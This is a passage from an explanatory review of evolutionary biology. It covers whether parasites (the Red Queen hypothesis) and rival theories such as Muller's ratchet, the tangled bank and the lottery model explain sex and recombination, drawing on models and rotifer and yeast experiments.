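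Real infection rates would not stay fixed in this way, and the argument does not apply to a parasite that is always mild. But it does imply that a biologist who measures virulence in one good season could wrongly rule a parasite out. In *Overview and Future Directions*, the last chapter of the same book, Lively still lists among the open questions whether parasites are virulent enough, and whether they evolve fast enough, to stop a clone.

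### Many clones at once

Lively's other early worry about the hypothesis was that new clones could keep spreading, because any clone is protected from parasites while it is rare. Suppose parasites have made one clone rare, and a mutation in the sexual population then produces a second clone with a different genotype. The second clone will also spread because it is rare, and so will a third. Lively and Howard argued in 1994 that clones should accumulate until together they are as genetically varied as the sexual population. Sex then no longer reduces infection, but its disadvantages are as large as before.

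Park and Bolker (2019), in *Bridging the gap between theory and data*, ran into this difficulty when they built a model to compare with data on snails. The sexual hosts in the model could have only ten genotypes. Park and Bolker had to limit how many of these could also arrive as clones, because otherwise the asexuals would easily have displaced the sexuals.

More genetic variety does not always help a sexual population resist replacement by a clone. Ashby and King (2015), in *Diversity and the maintenance of sex by parasites*, start from the fact that disease spreads more slowly through genetically mixed populations. Suppose that a parasite can infect only one genotype, and that one infected host would infect five others if the whole population had that genotype. With six equally common genotypes, only a sixth of those contacts are suitable, so each infection leads to fewer than one new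 infection on average and the parasite dies out. A clone that arrives in such a population is protected by the sexuals' variety, so it can multiply with almost no disease, and it does not have to produce males.

To see how these effects balance, Ashby and King simulated finite populations in which individual hosts were born, mated, caught parasites and died. Each population began with only sexual hosts. After 2,000 units of time, clones of every possible genotype started to arrive at random, and each run continued for another 5,000 units. Ashby and King ran every combination of settings 250 times.

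The number of genes involved in infection determined how varied the sexuals could be. With four genes or fewer, 63 percent of the populations died out before any clones arrived, and in those that survived, clones almost always replaced the sexuals, even when the cost of sex was less than twofold. With more than four genes, the result depended on how easily the parasite spread. At the higher of two transmission rates, the sexuals persisted in nearly every run. At half that rate, they did best with an intermediate number of genes and tended to lose to the clones when they had more.

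The more easily parasites spread, the sooner they cause an epidemic in a new clone. An early epidemic often eliminates the clone before the next one appears. If parasites spread slowly, the clone may survive until others arrive, and clones can begin to accumulate as Lively and Howard described.

In *An epidemiological model of host-parasite coevolution and sex*, Lively (2010) had found that parasites could stop a clone from replacing a sexual population. In his model, each host's exposure to parasites depended on how many hosts were infected in the previous generation. As the clone replaces the varied sexuals, the population becomes more uniform, an epidemic follows and the sexuals recover. Ashby and King often saw the same sequence in their simulations, but their sexual populations could die out by chance while they were small. Lively's model had no chance events and only one invasion by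 a clone. According to Ashby and King, its sexuals would eventually have been replaced if clones had kept arriving.

So the hypothesis works only if new clones are rare or something removes old ones. Some old clones will die out by chance once parasites have made them scarce, and harmful mutations may remove others. Species differ in how often their sexual populations produce viable clones, and where this happens often, parasites alone are unlikely to protect sex for long.

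### When host numbers change

The two-host example in the previous section, which produced widening swings, left out changes in the total number of hosts. A severe epidemic leaves fewer hosts, which makes it harder for the parasite to spread. Park and Bolker cite a 2018 study by Ailene MacPherson and Sarah Otto in which Red Queen cycles did not persist once the model tracked how an epidemic develops.

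Ashby and Gupta (2014), in *Parasitic castration promotes coevolutionary cycling but also imposes a cost on sex*, worked out when the cycles last in one model of this kind. In the simplest version, each type of asexual host has its own parasite. Healthy hosts give birth at a rate *r* and die at a rate *μ*, and infection adds *α* to the death rate and reduces fertility to a fraction *f* of normal. Small swings around the balance point then shrink at the rate

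*rf*(*r* − *μ*) / [2(*α* + *μ* − *rf*)].

This is zero only if *f* is zero, so the cycles continue indefinitely only when the parasite sterilizes its host completely. Otherwise, infected hosts keep producing offspring of the genotype that is doing badly, which slows its decline and gives the parasite new hosts.

The damping can be strong. Suppose the birth rate is twice the natural death rate and the parasite doubles the death rate. If infected hosts keep a tenth of their fertility, each swing is about 78 percent as large as the one before. If they keep half, it is about 9 percent as large, so the cycling ends almost immediately. Ashby and Gupta found in numerical simulations that sexual hosts behave in much the same way.

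Sterilizing parasites can leave even a fertile sexual animal without a fertile partner, which a clone does not need. Ashby and Gupta give the chance of finding at least one fertile partner as 1 − (1 − *F*)^*m*, where *F* is the fertile fraction of the sexuals and *m* is the number of mating attempts. If parasites have sterilized 60 percent of the sexuals, the chance is 40 percent with one attempt and 78 percent with three. Sterilizing parasites, which are best able to keep the cycles going, therefore also add to the disadvantage of sex, especially in animals that mate only once or twice.

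These models describe populations without outside disturbances. The review *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites* lists environmental changes and chance events among the causes of fluctuating selection, and either could restart cycles that would otherwise fade. It is hard to tell from theory how often this happens in nature.

### Keeping sex without cycles

The end of the cycles need not mean the end of sex. Parasites can also hold sexuals and clones at a stable balance, with neither group gaining. At that point the clone's losses to infection exactly cancel the cost of males, so virulence equals the threshold 1/(2*Ic* − *Is*). Solving for the clone's infection rate gives

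*Ic* = (1/*v* + *Is*) / 2.

If a parasite sterilizes its hosts and infects 10 percent of the sexuals, the balance comes when 55 percent of the clones are infected. If its virulence is 0.7 instead, the balance comes at 76 percent. The balance is stable if infection among the clones rises with their share of the population and the parasite responds without much delay. Clones then increase when they are scarcer than at the balance point, because a smaller proportion of them is infected, and decrease when they are more common. *The Ecological Hypotheses* says the result can be either a steady mixture or continuing oscillations, and associates the oscillations with highly virulent parasites.

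The mixture can last without any further evolution, as long as the sexuals are more varied than the clones and so less infected on average. A mixed field of crops benefits in a similar way, but here the sexuals and the clones compete, and the clone's uniformity puts it at a disadvantage.

Population density matters a good deal, because in a sparse population the parasite may never reach 55 percent of the clones, and the clone then takes over. A parasite that kills its host quickly has less time to spread, as Ashby and Gupta point out, so a deadlier parasite can infect fewer hosts. A parasite that sterilizes its host without killing it prevents just as much reproduction, and the host goes on infecting others. The clone's genotype also matters, because a clone with two different sets of resistance alleles may share parasites with more of the sexuals than a clone with two identical sets would.

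The absence of cycles in a wild population therefore doesn't rule out a role for parasites in keeping it sexual. But a stable balance always leaves some clones, so it can explain mixed populations, such as the snails of Lake Alexandrina, more easily than it can explain the many species with no asexual members. A stable balance is also as vulnerable as the cycles to a succession of clones. A new clone with a different genotype would at first be about as lightly infected as the sexuals but multiply twice as fast, so it would spread until parasites that could infect it became common.

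## When parasites favour genes for more sex and recombination

Many sexual species have no clones to compete with, but their members still differ genetically in how often they reproduce sexually, or in how much recombination occurs when they make eggs and sperm. Otto gives examples from fungi, which vary in how readily they mate, and from plants, some of which can make seed asexually. Geneticists call an allele that affects either trait a modifier allele. In most models it has no other effect on its carrier, so it spreads or disappears depending on which other alleles it ends up with.

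Parasites can stop a clone from spreading without favouring a modifier allele for more recombination. An allele that makes its carrier fully asexual stays with the genotype in which it arose, so their frequencies change together. An allele for more recombination may help to produce a resistant combination of genes, but recombination can separate it from that combination in the next generation. Kouyos, Salathé and Bonhoeffer (2007), in *The Red Queen and the persistence of linkage-disequilibrium oscillations*, used the same model to compare sexual with asexual hosts and high with low recombination, assuming no cost of sex. Sexual hosts outcompeted asexual ones under the vast majority of infection rules, but high recombination outcompeted low recombination only when selection was strong. Sex outcompetes asexuality more easily than high recombination outcompetes low recombination only if the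 cost of sex is small or absent. Extra recombination in a species that is already sexual requires no extra males, so it does not add to the twofold cost.

### How a modifier gains or loses

Otto compares surviving parents to poker players who have just won a round. None would want to shuffle a winning hand with another winner's. But if the rules changed often enough, they might do better to shuffle.

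Suppose, for example, that each host has one copy of each of two resistance genes, with alleles *A* or *a* at the first and *B* or *b* at the second. Parasites have recently infected mainly *Ab* and *aB* hosts, so *AB* and *ab* now make up 40 percent of the population each, and *Ab* and *aB* only 10 percent each. A rare modifier allele, *M*, at a third gene makes the two resistance genes recombine freely, while the usual allele, *m*, keeps them together. Half of the offspring with *M* get both resistance alleles from one parent, and half get one from each parent, so 35 percent of them are *Ab* or *aB*, compared with 20 percent of the offspring with *m*.

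The parasites have now adapted to *AB* and *ab*. In this example, hosts with these combinations leave 0.5 times as many offspring as a healthy host, and hosts with the other two leave 0.9 times as many. Carriers of *m* average 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, and carriers of *M* average 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.64. The ratio of *M* to *m* rises by 10 percent, although *M* itself gives no protection. It spreads because more of its copies are in hosts that the parasites can't easily infect. If the parasites had kept attacking *Ab* and *aB* instead, the ratio would have fallen by 7 percent.

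*AB* and *ab* are each more common than the 25 percent that chance would produce. This is an example of linkage disequilibrium, a statistical association between alleles at different genes. Kouyos and colleagues point out that the only genetic effect of shuffling is to reduce such associations. Shuffling therefore helps when the overrepresented combinations are now bad and does harm when they are still good. They are good in a population at equilibrium under constant selection, and in the first generation of modifier models, from 1956 onwards, only alleles that reduced recombination spread.

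The speed of the cycles matters because the benefit is short-lived. If parasites keep attacking *AB* and *ab* in the example, these combinations fall from 80 percent of the non-recombining hosts to 69, 55 and then 41 percent over three generations. The immediate advantage of *M* shrinks from 10 percent to 6 and then 2. It becomes a disadvantage of 3 percent in the fourth generation and 8 percent by the sixth, because the common combinations are the good ones again. If *M* is on a different chromosome from the resistance genes, it also loses about half its association with the good combinations at each mating.

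According to Otto, high rates of recombination evolve in such models only if selection switches which pair of combinations it favours every two to five generations. Slower cycles favour only low rates. This result comes from work by Andrew Peters and Curtis Lively (1999) and by Sylvain Gandon and Otto (2007). The 2007 study also covered changes in the physical environment, so parasites are not the only possible cause of rapid switching. It is unclear whether parasites often cause selection to switch this fast. In *Selection for Plastic, Pathogen-Inducible Recombination in a Red Queen Model* (2021), which modelled hosts with two copies of each gene, the cycles lasted more than 25 generations even under the strongest selection.

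### Hamilton's simulated hosts

Hamilton and colleagues produced one of the best-known results supporting the parasite hypothesis, using a simulation that included the full twofold cost of sex. They simulated 200 hosts that could first breed at 14 and had an average generation of 27 years, roughly like early humans. Between 2 and 12 species of parasite attacked the hosts, each with a generation of about one year, and the hosts had separate resistance genes for each species. Every year each host picked up one parasite of every species, and the program counted how many of the parasites' alleles matched the host's. It then killed the 14 hosts with the worst overall scores.

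Each run started with equal numbers of sexual and asexual hosts and lasted 400 years. Sex won more often when there were more resistance genes, and it won almost every time with about a dozen genes and a low mutation rate. If parasites eliminated a combination of resistance alleles, asexual hosts could regain it only by mutation, while sexual hosts could rebuild it by mating because the alleles survived in other combinations. In a much longer run of 7,000 generations, in which sexual hosts could mutate into asexual ones but not back, the asexuals hardly ever reached half the population before declining again.

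The result depended on several assumptions. Parasites had short generations and a high mutation rate, so they adapted fast. A fixed number of hosts died each year, and only those ranked near the bottom, so a host with one bad allele could survive if its other genes were good. This kept temporarily bad alleles in the population until they became useful again. Hamilton and colleagues found that sex did less well when survival did not depend on rank. The population had only 200 hosts, so chance also had a large influence. Otto notes that chance seems to matter more when several parasites attack different host genes, as they did here.

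Most importantly for this question, the gene for sex was all-or-nothing. Sexual hosts mated only with each other and asexual hosts did not mate, so apart from mutation, a sexual group was still competing with clones. Graham Bell and John Maynard Smith had tested a true recombination modifier in 1987. In one of their models, which resembled Hamilton's simplest case, an allele for free recombination rose from 1 in 100,000 to 250 in 100,000 over 2,000 generations and then stayed at about that level. Hamilton and colleagues attributed this poor result partly to how selection worked in the model, and thought that two resistance genes were too few.

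### Why parasites often select against sex

In *Species interactions and the evolution of sex*, Otto and Nuismer (2004) argued that earlier studies supporting the Red Queen hypothesis had examined only a narrow range of conditions. They derived general formulas for many genetic and ecological interactions between species and found that these interactions typically select against sex.

The main obstacle is epistasis, in which the combined effect of alleles at different genes on fitness differs from what their separate effects would predict. Suppose every parasite is type *AB*, infects only *AB* hosts and halves their reproduction. Changing either resistance gene doubles an *AB* host's number of offspring. If the effects multiplied, changing both would quadruple it, but it only doubles, because one mismatch already gives full protection. This is very strong epistasis, and matching-alleles infection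 produces it almost by definition.

Weak epistasis can favour recombination even under steady selection. Recombination immediately breaks up some good combinations, but it also brings together good alleles from different individuals, which gives selection more variation to act on later. The later gain exceeds the immediate loss only when epistasis is within a narrow range. Otto gives an example with two genes, where a bad allele at either one reduces fitness by 10 percent. Without epistasis, a host with both bad alleles has a fitness of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. High recombination can persist only if that host's fitness is between about 0.78 and 0.81. Agrawal (2006), in *Similarity Selection and the Evolution of Sex*, explains that Otto and Nuismer found the same kind of limit for selection by parasites, and that parasites usually produce epistasis too strong to fall within it.

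In animals and plants with two copies of each gene, sex separates the two copies as well as reshuffling different genes. In many models of infection, heterozygotes are always better protected than other hosts, or always worse. Parasites may make allele frequencies rise and fall in these models, but heterozygotes never switch between being better and worse protected, so separating the copies brings no short-term benefit. When Agrawal simulated hosts with two gene copies, matching-alleles infection and high virulence, an allele for more recombination spread while an allele for more sexual reproduction declined. Models of hosts with a single copy of each gene may therefore overstate how much parasites favour sex.

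### Offspring that meet their mother's parasites

All these models assumed that hosts meet parasites at random. Agrawal questioned this because young animals often live where their mothers have been, and many bacteria that infect plants can travel in the seed. A parasite that has infected the mother can infect her genotype, so an offspring identical to her is at greater risk than one that differs. Agrawal calls this penalty for resembling the mother "similarity selection", and contrasts it with "genotypic selection", which depends only on an individual's own genes. William Rice had discussed the idea at length in 1983, but nobody had worked out how much it mattered compared with genotypic selection.

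If most parasites come from unrelated hosts, similarity selection is weak, and Agrawal's equations show that it has almost no influence on the resistance genes. It can influence a modifier much more, because the pressure on a modifier depends roughly on the strength of selection multiplied by the strength of the genetic association it acts on. Similarity selection acts on the resemblance between mother and offspring, which is strong because the offspring inherits her genes. The associations between alleles within an individual, on which genotypic selection acts, are weaker because sex reshuffles the alleles.

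For example, genotypic selection with a strength of 0.1, acting on an association of 0.1, produces a pressure of 0.01. Similarity selection of 0.01, acting on an association close to 1, produces the same pressure. Similarity selection of 0.02 would therefore determine whether sex increases, despite being five times weaker than genotypic selection. This does not hold in populations that seldom have sex, because associations within individuals can become strong there. Agrawal therefore expects parasites to be better at maintaining frequent sex than at making it evolve.

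Similarity selection also reverses the usual prediction about virulence. Parasites must be very harmful to stop a clone with a twofold advantage, but a mother with a very harmful infection leaves few offspring to catch it from her. If virulence is *v*, infected mothers leave 1 − *v* times as many offspring as healthy ones, and an offspring that catches the parasite loses a fraction *v* of its own reproduction. The total effect is roughly proportional to *v*(1 − *v*), which is largest at intermediate virulence. Genotypic selection is proportional to *v*, so similarity selection is strongest relative to it when virulence is low. Infection must also be common, because only infected mothers can pass the parasite to their offspring.

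In Agrawal's simulations, parasites selected against sex when hosts met them only at random, but often favoured it when hosts were also exposed to their mothers' parasites. For example, more sex evolved in 90 percent of runs when virulence was 0.2, half of all offspring were already sexual, and hosts met an average of one parasite at random and 0.1 from their mothers. Under gene-for-gene infection, which Kouyos and colleagues describe as generally selecting against sex, very little exposure to the mother's parasites was enough to favour it.

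The simulations did not include the cost of males, and Agrawal thinks parasites are unlikely to make up for all of it. The mechanism has a negligible effect where offspring or parasites disperse widely before they meet. It also explains sex better than it explains recombination. In hosts with two copies of each gene, recombination does not change how much offspring vary in the number of alleles they share with their mother, so similarity selection does not give recombination the advantage it gives sex.

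Similarity selection can work without cycles, as a model of an unusual kind of parasite shows. Aubier, Galipaud and colleagues (2020), in *Transmissible cancers and the evolution of sex under the Red Queen hypothesis*, modelled cancers that spread between animals, as they do among Tasmanian devils. New cancers arise from the hosts' own tissue, so they match the common host genotypes without delay. In one simulation, the cycles stopped when new cancers made up a tenth of the total. Without such cycles, random encounters no longer favoured sex, but transmission from mother to offspring still could. Aubier and colleagues say similarity selection needs more theoretical and empirical support, and they knew of only two other models that covered it.

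### Fast parasites and fading cycles

Agrawal changed how hosts meet parasites, but the outcome also depends on what happens to a parasite that fails to infect. *Rapid parasite adaptation drives selection for high recombination rates* (Salathé, Kouyos and colleagues, 2008) assumes that such parasites suffer a severe loss of fitness, which is realistic for many species that cannot live without a host. This strong selection, together with short generations, usually makes parasites better adapted to their hosts than the hosts are to them. Common combinations of host genes are then often bad, so high recombination can spread largely regardless of virulence.

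This partly answers the objection that most parasites are too mild, but Otto found that it depends on the resistance genes being similarly important. In Otto's simulations, a parasite had to match the host at one gene to infect it, and a mismatch at a second gene gave the host some chance of clearing the infection. Alleles for more recombination spread only if that chance was high. When the chance is low, the first gene largely decides the outcome, so it matters little which allele of the second gene accompanies it.

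Kouyos and colleagues found another weakness when they changed the timing of events in a standard model. When parasites adapted for five generations before affecting the hosts, or when births and deaths happened continuously, the swings in linkage disequilibrium died away, and so did the selection on recombination. Chance changes in a finite host population could keep the swings going, but the swings were smaller in larger populations. If real hosts behave like this, parasites should favour recombination more in small populations than in very large ones.

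Switches every two to five generations may be less necessary than they seemed. In *Red Queen Dynamics with Non-Standard Fitness Interactions*, Engelstädter and Bonhoeffer (2009) filled tables of host and parasite fitness with random numbers and kept those in which a gain for one side usually meant a loss for the other. They simulated 10,000 of these tables at each strength of selection. With the strongest selection on both sides, a modifier for more recombination increased in 42 percent of cases and decreased in 21 percent. With the weakest, it increased in 6 percent and decreased in 46 percent. They never saw switches as fast as every two to five generations. Recombination sometimes increased even when the same combinations stayed overrepresented, which suggests that its delayed benefits can be enough.

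These percentages describe random tables, not real species, and the modifier raised recombination only to 0.1, a moderate rate compared with 0.5 for free recombination. The simulations do show that a modifier's fate is hard to predict. Engelstädter and Bonhoeffer concluded that even a complete record of gene frequencies over a long period would not generally reveal whether selection favours recombination. A more direct approach is to let hosts and parasites evolve together and measure recombination. *Antagonistic experimental coevolution with a parasite increases host recombination frequency* (2012) reported that recombination rose in beetles that evolved this way.

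The table below sets out the main conditions in these models, without the cost of males.

| Condition | Effect on alleles for more sex or recombination | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Constant selection, population at equilibrium | Opposes both | The common combinations are the good ones |
| Selection on combinations reverses every 2–5 generations | Favours high recombination | Combinations that were recently good are now bad |
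| Selection reverses more slowly | Favours low recombination at most | Good combinations stay good for longer |
| Strong epistasis without fast reversals | Opposes both | The immediate loss exceeds the later gain |
| Parasites that fail to infect lose most of their fitness | Can favour high recombination, even at low virulence | Parasites adapt quickly to common combinations |
| One resistance gene matters much more than the other | Weakens or removes the advantage of recombination | Shuffling the minor gene changes little |
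| Heterozygotes are always better protected, or always worse | Opposes more sex, though recombination may still spread | Separating the two gene copies brings no short-term benefit |
| Offspring often meet their mother's parasites | Favours sex, especially when infection is common and mild | Resembling the mother increases the risk of infection |
| Large host population in which cycles fade | Weakens selection for recombination | The swings in linkage disequilibrium become very small |

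## Rival explanations of sex and how to tell them apart

Parasites are one of many possible reasons for having varied offspring. Biologists have proposed at least two dozen explanations of sex, according to *The Ecological Hypotheses*. The main rivals to the Red Queen hypothesis explain sex by changeable weather, competition for food, or harmful and useful mutations.

### Unpredictable places and crowded ones

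George Williams's 1975 explanation, now known as the lottery model, compares offspring to lottery tickets. An asexual mother holds many copies of one ticket, while a sexual mother holds many different tickets. If next year's conditions are unpredictable, the sexual mother is more likely to have at least some offspring that suit them.

Lively illustrates the idea with two crops. Over five years, a uniform crop yields 350, 400, 300, 100 and 50, and a mixed crop yields 250, 250, 200, 200 and 200. The uniform crop has the higher average, 240 against 220. But reproduction multiplies from one generation to the next, so the better measure is the geometric mean, the fifth root of the product of the five yields. The mixed crop has the higher geometric mean, 219 against 184.

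This example leaves out the twofold cost of sex. Doubling the uniform crop's yields to represent that cost raises its geometric mean to 368, and the mixed crop then has the higher mean only if the uniform crop's yield in the worst year drops from 100 to about 7. The weather would have to keep nearly wiping out the clone about once every five generations.

The lottery model and the Red Queen hypothesis both involve an environment that changes over time. In the lottery model, though, the change affects genotypes regardless of how common they are. A drought, for example, kills common and rare genotypes alike if they need water, so a clone that happens to suit the conditions can spread without putting itself at greater risk. Lively remarks that parasites switching at random between host genotypes would also fit the lottery model.

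Competition for food can penalize common types. In the tangled bank hypothesis, which Graham Bell named in 1982 after a passage in Darwin, varied offspring compete less with each other because they use different resources. In an example Lively gives students, everyone prefers pizza, but once enough people are eating it, anyone who can live on broccoli does better.

Robert Vrijenhoek, who studied the Mexican topminnows, proposed a similar idea, the frozen niche-variation model. A new clone copies one genotype from the sexual population and so "freezes" one set of feeding habits. Suppose a sexual population lives on ten kinds of food and a clone specializes in one of them. The clone multiplies faster and takes over that food, but the other nine still support the sexuals, so sexuals and clones can live side by side.

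The sexuals are safe only until there are enough clones to use all ten foods. A succession of clones creates the same difficulty for the Red Queen hypothesis. The tangled bank also needs fairly special conditions to keep a population varied. In Howard Levene's 1953 example, two alleles both persist when two copies of either one raise fitness by half in one habitat and lower it by a third in the other. If the trade-offs are weaker, or one habitat is much more common, one allele may take over.

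Varying population density could test the idea. If food is plentiful, sharing a food preference with neighbours does no harm, so the benefit of being different should disappear at low density. But parasites also tend to spread better in dense populations, so an experiment would have to exclude them.

### Getting rid of harmful mutations

Daughters in an asexual lineage inherit all their mother's harmful mutations and sometimes acquire new ones. In 1964 the geneticist Hermann Muller pointed out that such a lineage cannot return to fewer mutations than its least burdened members carry, unless a very rare mutation reverses an earlier one. If those members all die by chance, or all their offspring have new mutations, the minimum rises by one. Biologists call this process Muller's ratchet and each rise a click. Sex can undo a click, because two parents with different mutations can have some offspring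 with fewer than either of them.

*The Ratchet and the Red Queen* gives John Haigh's 1978 formula for the number of individuals in the least burdened group:

*n*₀ = *N*e^(−*U*/*s*),

where *N* is the size of the asexual population, *U* is the average number of new harmful mutations per offspring and *s* is the fraction of fitness lost to each mutation. In a population of 100,000, with *U* at 0.2 and *s* at 0.02, the group has only about five members. The ratchet clicked four times in 400 generations in a simulation with these values.

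Four clicks of Muller's ratchet lower the clone's fitness by about 8 percent. At that rate, the clone would take about 3,400 generations to lose half its fitness, and with it the twofold advantage, but a clone can replace a large sexual population in under 50 generations. The ratchet may explain why few asexual lineages are old, but it acts too slowly to stop a clone from replacing a sexual population.

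Alexey Kondrashov's threshold model works faster because it assumes that harmful mutations become more damaging in combination. In its extreme form, mutations do no harm up to a certain number, and one more kills the individual. Mutations build up in a clone until nearly all its members are at the limit. From then on, only daughters with no new mutations survive, a fraction e^(−*U*) of the total. Sex distributes mutations unevenly among offspring. Offspring that get too many die, removing many mutations at once, while others end up well below the limit.

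To make up for a twofold cost, the surviving fraction of sexual offspring must be more than 2e^(−*U*), where *U* is the average number of new harmful mutations per offspring. If *U* is 0.5, the fraction would have to exceed 1.21, which is impossible. If *U* is 1, more than 74 percent must survive, and if it is 2, more than 27 percent. The model therefore works only if *U* is roughly 1 or more, and many microbes have far lower mutation rates. Harmful mutations must also do more damage together than their separate effects would predict, and experiments have not found that they generally do.

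A new clone also starts below the limit. Suppose its founder could carry ten more mutations and *U* is 1. The clone takes about 30 generations to reach the point where it loses half its daughters each generation. By then the ratio of clones to sexuals has grown about 24,000-fold, even if no sexual offspring have died of their mutations. That is enough for a single female's descendants to take over a population of a few thousand, but not one of a million.

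### Bringing good mutations together

Over a century ago, August Weismann argued that sex provides the variation that natural selection needs. R. A. Fisher and Muller made the argument more precise around 1930. Suppose two useful mutations arise in different members of an asexual population, and each raises fitness by 10 percent. The two lineages compete, and one mutation is lost unless it arises again in the other lineage. In a sexual population, some offspring inherit both mutations and have a relative fitness of 1.21 (1.1 × 1.1).

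William Hill and Alan Robertson showed in 1966 that selection on one gene interferes with selection on others in any finite population. A useful mutation may first appear in an individual with several harmful ones and disappear with them, or it may spread and carry them with it. Recombination separates the useful mutation from the harmful ones. In *Sex, Recombination, and the Efficacy of Selection*, Burt (2000) called Weismann's hypothesis the leading candidate for the function of sex but added that a full account needs many other principles.

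Sex may benefit a population without an allele for sex spreading within it. A sexual population can adapt faster than an asexual one and still be replaced by a clone that arises within it, if the clone's immediate advantage is greater. The benefit of faster adaptation also shrinks once the population has adapted to its surroundings.

The theories make different predictions, although some of these overlap:

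| Theory | Where sex should be common | How fast the benefit acts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Places with severe, unpredictable physical change | In the first bad generation | Clones are most common in such places |
| Tangled bank, frozen niche | Crowded places with many kinds of food | Every generation, while food is short | Mixed groups do no better than uniform ones when crowded |
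| Muller's ratchet | Species whose clones soon collapse under mutations | Hundreds or thousands of generations | Old clones carry no more harmful mutations than their sexual relatives |
| Kondrashov's threshold | Species with about one or more new harmful mutations per offspring | Tens of generations | Mutation rates are low, or harmful mutations do not compound |
| Faster adaptation | Populations that face new conditions | Tens of generations, until adaptation slows | Alleles for sex do not spread while a population adapts |
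| Red Queen | Places with common, virulent parasites | Tens of generations, after a delay | Clones that become common do not become more infected |

Biologists have compared several of these predictions in wild New Zealand snails. Laboratory experiments can change one condition at a time, and the most direct ones let animals evolve higher or lower rates of sexual reproduction.

### Rotifers in mixed and new surroundings

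The rotifer *Brachionus calyciflorus* is a tiny freshwater animal that usually reproduces asexually. When it is crowded, a chemical released by other rotifers triggers sexual reproduction. Some genotypes respond more readily than others, so the rate of sex can evolve.

Becks and Agrawal (2010), in *Higher rates of sex evolve in spatially heterogeneous environments*, kept rotifers in populations of about 10,000, each divided between two flasks. Some populations had good food in both flasks, some had poor food in both, and some had good food in one and poor food in the other. Every week they moved rotifers between the paired flasks, at rates equivalent to about 1 or 10 percent migration per generation. To measure the tendency to have sex, they took 84 rotifers from each population, bred their descendants under standard conditions and exposed them to a fixed dose of the chemical signal.

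Sex declined rapidly in rotifer populations with only one kind of food. Late in the experiment, sex produced about 7 percent of their eggs, compared with 15 percent in populations with both kinds. Mixed food might only have slowed the loss of sex, so in week 14 Becks and Agrawal pooled all the rotifers and restarted the populations at an intermediate rate of sex. Six weeks later, the tendency to have sex had risen in the populations with mixed food and fallen in the others. In Scientific American's *Randy Rotifers*, Sarah Otto said she was surprised by how quickly it rose.

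The benefit may come from migration. Rotifers arriving from the other flask bring combinations of alleles suited to the food there, and sex breaks these up. This explanation differs from the tangled bank, in which varied offspring benefit because they compete less with each other. The experiment was not designed to identify the mechanism, and Becks and Agrawal were somewhat surprised that the migration rate made little difference. Populations ten times larger gave the same result, so theories that rely on chance in small populations probably do not explain it.

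In every treatment, the rate of sex also ended up lower than it had been among the rotifers that started the experiment, which were newly hatched from eggs collected in the field. Something in the lake apparently favours more sex than mixed food does, and Becks and Agrawal mention parasites as one possibility.

The rate of sex had risen briefly in all the populations at the start of that experiment, when the food was new to them. Becks and Agrawal (2012) followed this up in *The Evolution of Sex Is Favoured During Adaptation to New Environments*, using two environments that differed in food and salt. Ten populations stayed in the environment to which they had adapted, and ten were moved to the other one. The moved populations crashed and then recovered over 70 days, about 45 asexual generations. Their rate of sex rose while they were adapting fastest and later fell. The populations that were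 not moved showed no such rise.

Becks and Agrawal also measured the lifetime reproduction of about 22,000 rotifers. Midway through adaptation, genotypes from sexual eggs had up to 30 to 50 percent more offspring than genotypes from asexual eggs. The advantage disappeared as the populations finished adapting, and sexual genotypes then did worse.

In a second test, the researchers made almost all the rotifers in a sample reproduce sexually and compared their offspring with the asexual offspring of other randomly chosen parents. Sex immediately lowered average fitness by about 20 percent in adapting populations and by 30 to 45 percent in the others. However, in adapting populations the best tenth of the sexual offspring were fitter than the best tenth of the asexual ones. These offspring left many descendants, which also carried alleles for more sex, so sexual genotypes later had the higher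 average fitness. *Sex initiates adaptive evolution by recombination between beneficial loci* (Scheuerl and Stelzer, 2017) found that the same species gained the most fitness early in adaptation when sex could combine useful alleles of different genes.

The rotifer results are good evidence that adaptation can favour alleles for sex, despite sex's real disadvantage. But sex produced only 5 to 7 percent of eggs at the start. An allele that slightly raises such a low rate has the disadvantage only in the few generations when it causes sex, and a good genotype can then multiply asexually for many generations. In a species that has only sexual offspring, every generation has the full disadvantage. Becks and Agrawal stress that the benefit was brief, and that only field data can show whether conditions change often enough to maintain it.

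### Useful and harmful mutations in yeast

*Disentangling the Benefits of Sex* describes how experiments on a green alga, yeast and the bacterium *E. coli* had already shown that lines with sex or recombination adapt faster to new environments. In 2016 Michael McDonald, Daniel Rice and Michael Desai used DNA sequencing to find out why. They grew six sexual and twelve asexual populations of baker's yeast for about 1,000 generations and made the sexual ones mate every 90 generations. The sexual populations gained more fitness than the asexual ones.

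The team then tracked mutations in four sexual and four asexual populations. In the asexual populations, 78 percent of the mutations that became common enough to detect took over the population, including some that were clearly harmful. Groups of mutations rose and fell together because they were stuck in the same lineage. In the sexual populations, only 16 percent took over, and the team found no harmful ones among them. Sex had brought useful mutations together and separated them from harmful ones, much as Fisher, Muller, Hill and Robertson had predicted.

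Goddard notes in *Sex accelerates adaptation* that these yeast had one copy of each chromosome, while most sexual species have two, and that they lived in a much simpler environment than most wild organisms do. A more serious limitation for the puzzle of sex is that the researchers decided when the yeast mated, and sexual and asexual yeast never competed in the same population. The experiment therefore explains how sex speeds up adaptation but cannot show whether the gain would exceed the cost of sex.

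Parasites could supply the continuing change that this theory needs. The computer model in *The maintenance of sex* combines Fisher's idea with the Red Queen by making hosts adapt to an endlessly evolving environment. A new allele may give its full benefit only to an individual with two copies. A clone needs two separate mutations to acquire both, whereas two sexual parents with one copy each can each pass one to the same offspring. When hosts in the model had fallen behind changes in their environment, sexual hosts therefore acquired these two-copy genotypes faster than clones did.

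### Parasites and mutations together

The ratchet alone is too slow to stop a clone, and parasites alone tend to leave a few of its members alive. Howard and Lively suggested in 1994 that each could make up for the other's weakness, because the ratchet clicks faster when parasites reduce a clone's numbers. In the earlier example, five of 100,000 clonal individuals have the fewest mutations. If a crash kills nine in ten individuals at random, there is a 59 percent chance that all five die and the ratchet clicks.

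Howard wrote a simulation that tracked every individual's infections and mutations, and introduced 20 members of a single clone into a sexual population. *The Ratchet and the Red Queen* describes three typical results. With mutations but no parasites, the clone eliminated the sexuals in fewer than 50 generations and died out itself about 450 generations later. With moderately virulent parasites but no mutations, the clone replaced the sexuals and persisted. With both, the clone spread at first but did not replace the sexuals. Its numbers then rose and fell in cycles, with each low point lower than the last, until it went extinct.

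In the simulation, moderate virulence was enough when offspring had an average of 0.5 to 1 new harmful mutation. Mutations might also remove old clones as fast as new ones arise. The simulation did not make infection worse for individuals with more mutations, an assumption that would have exaggerated the effect of parasites. But it tested only one clone at a time, and its mutation rates are high for many species.

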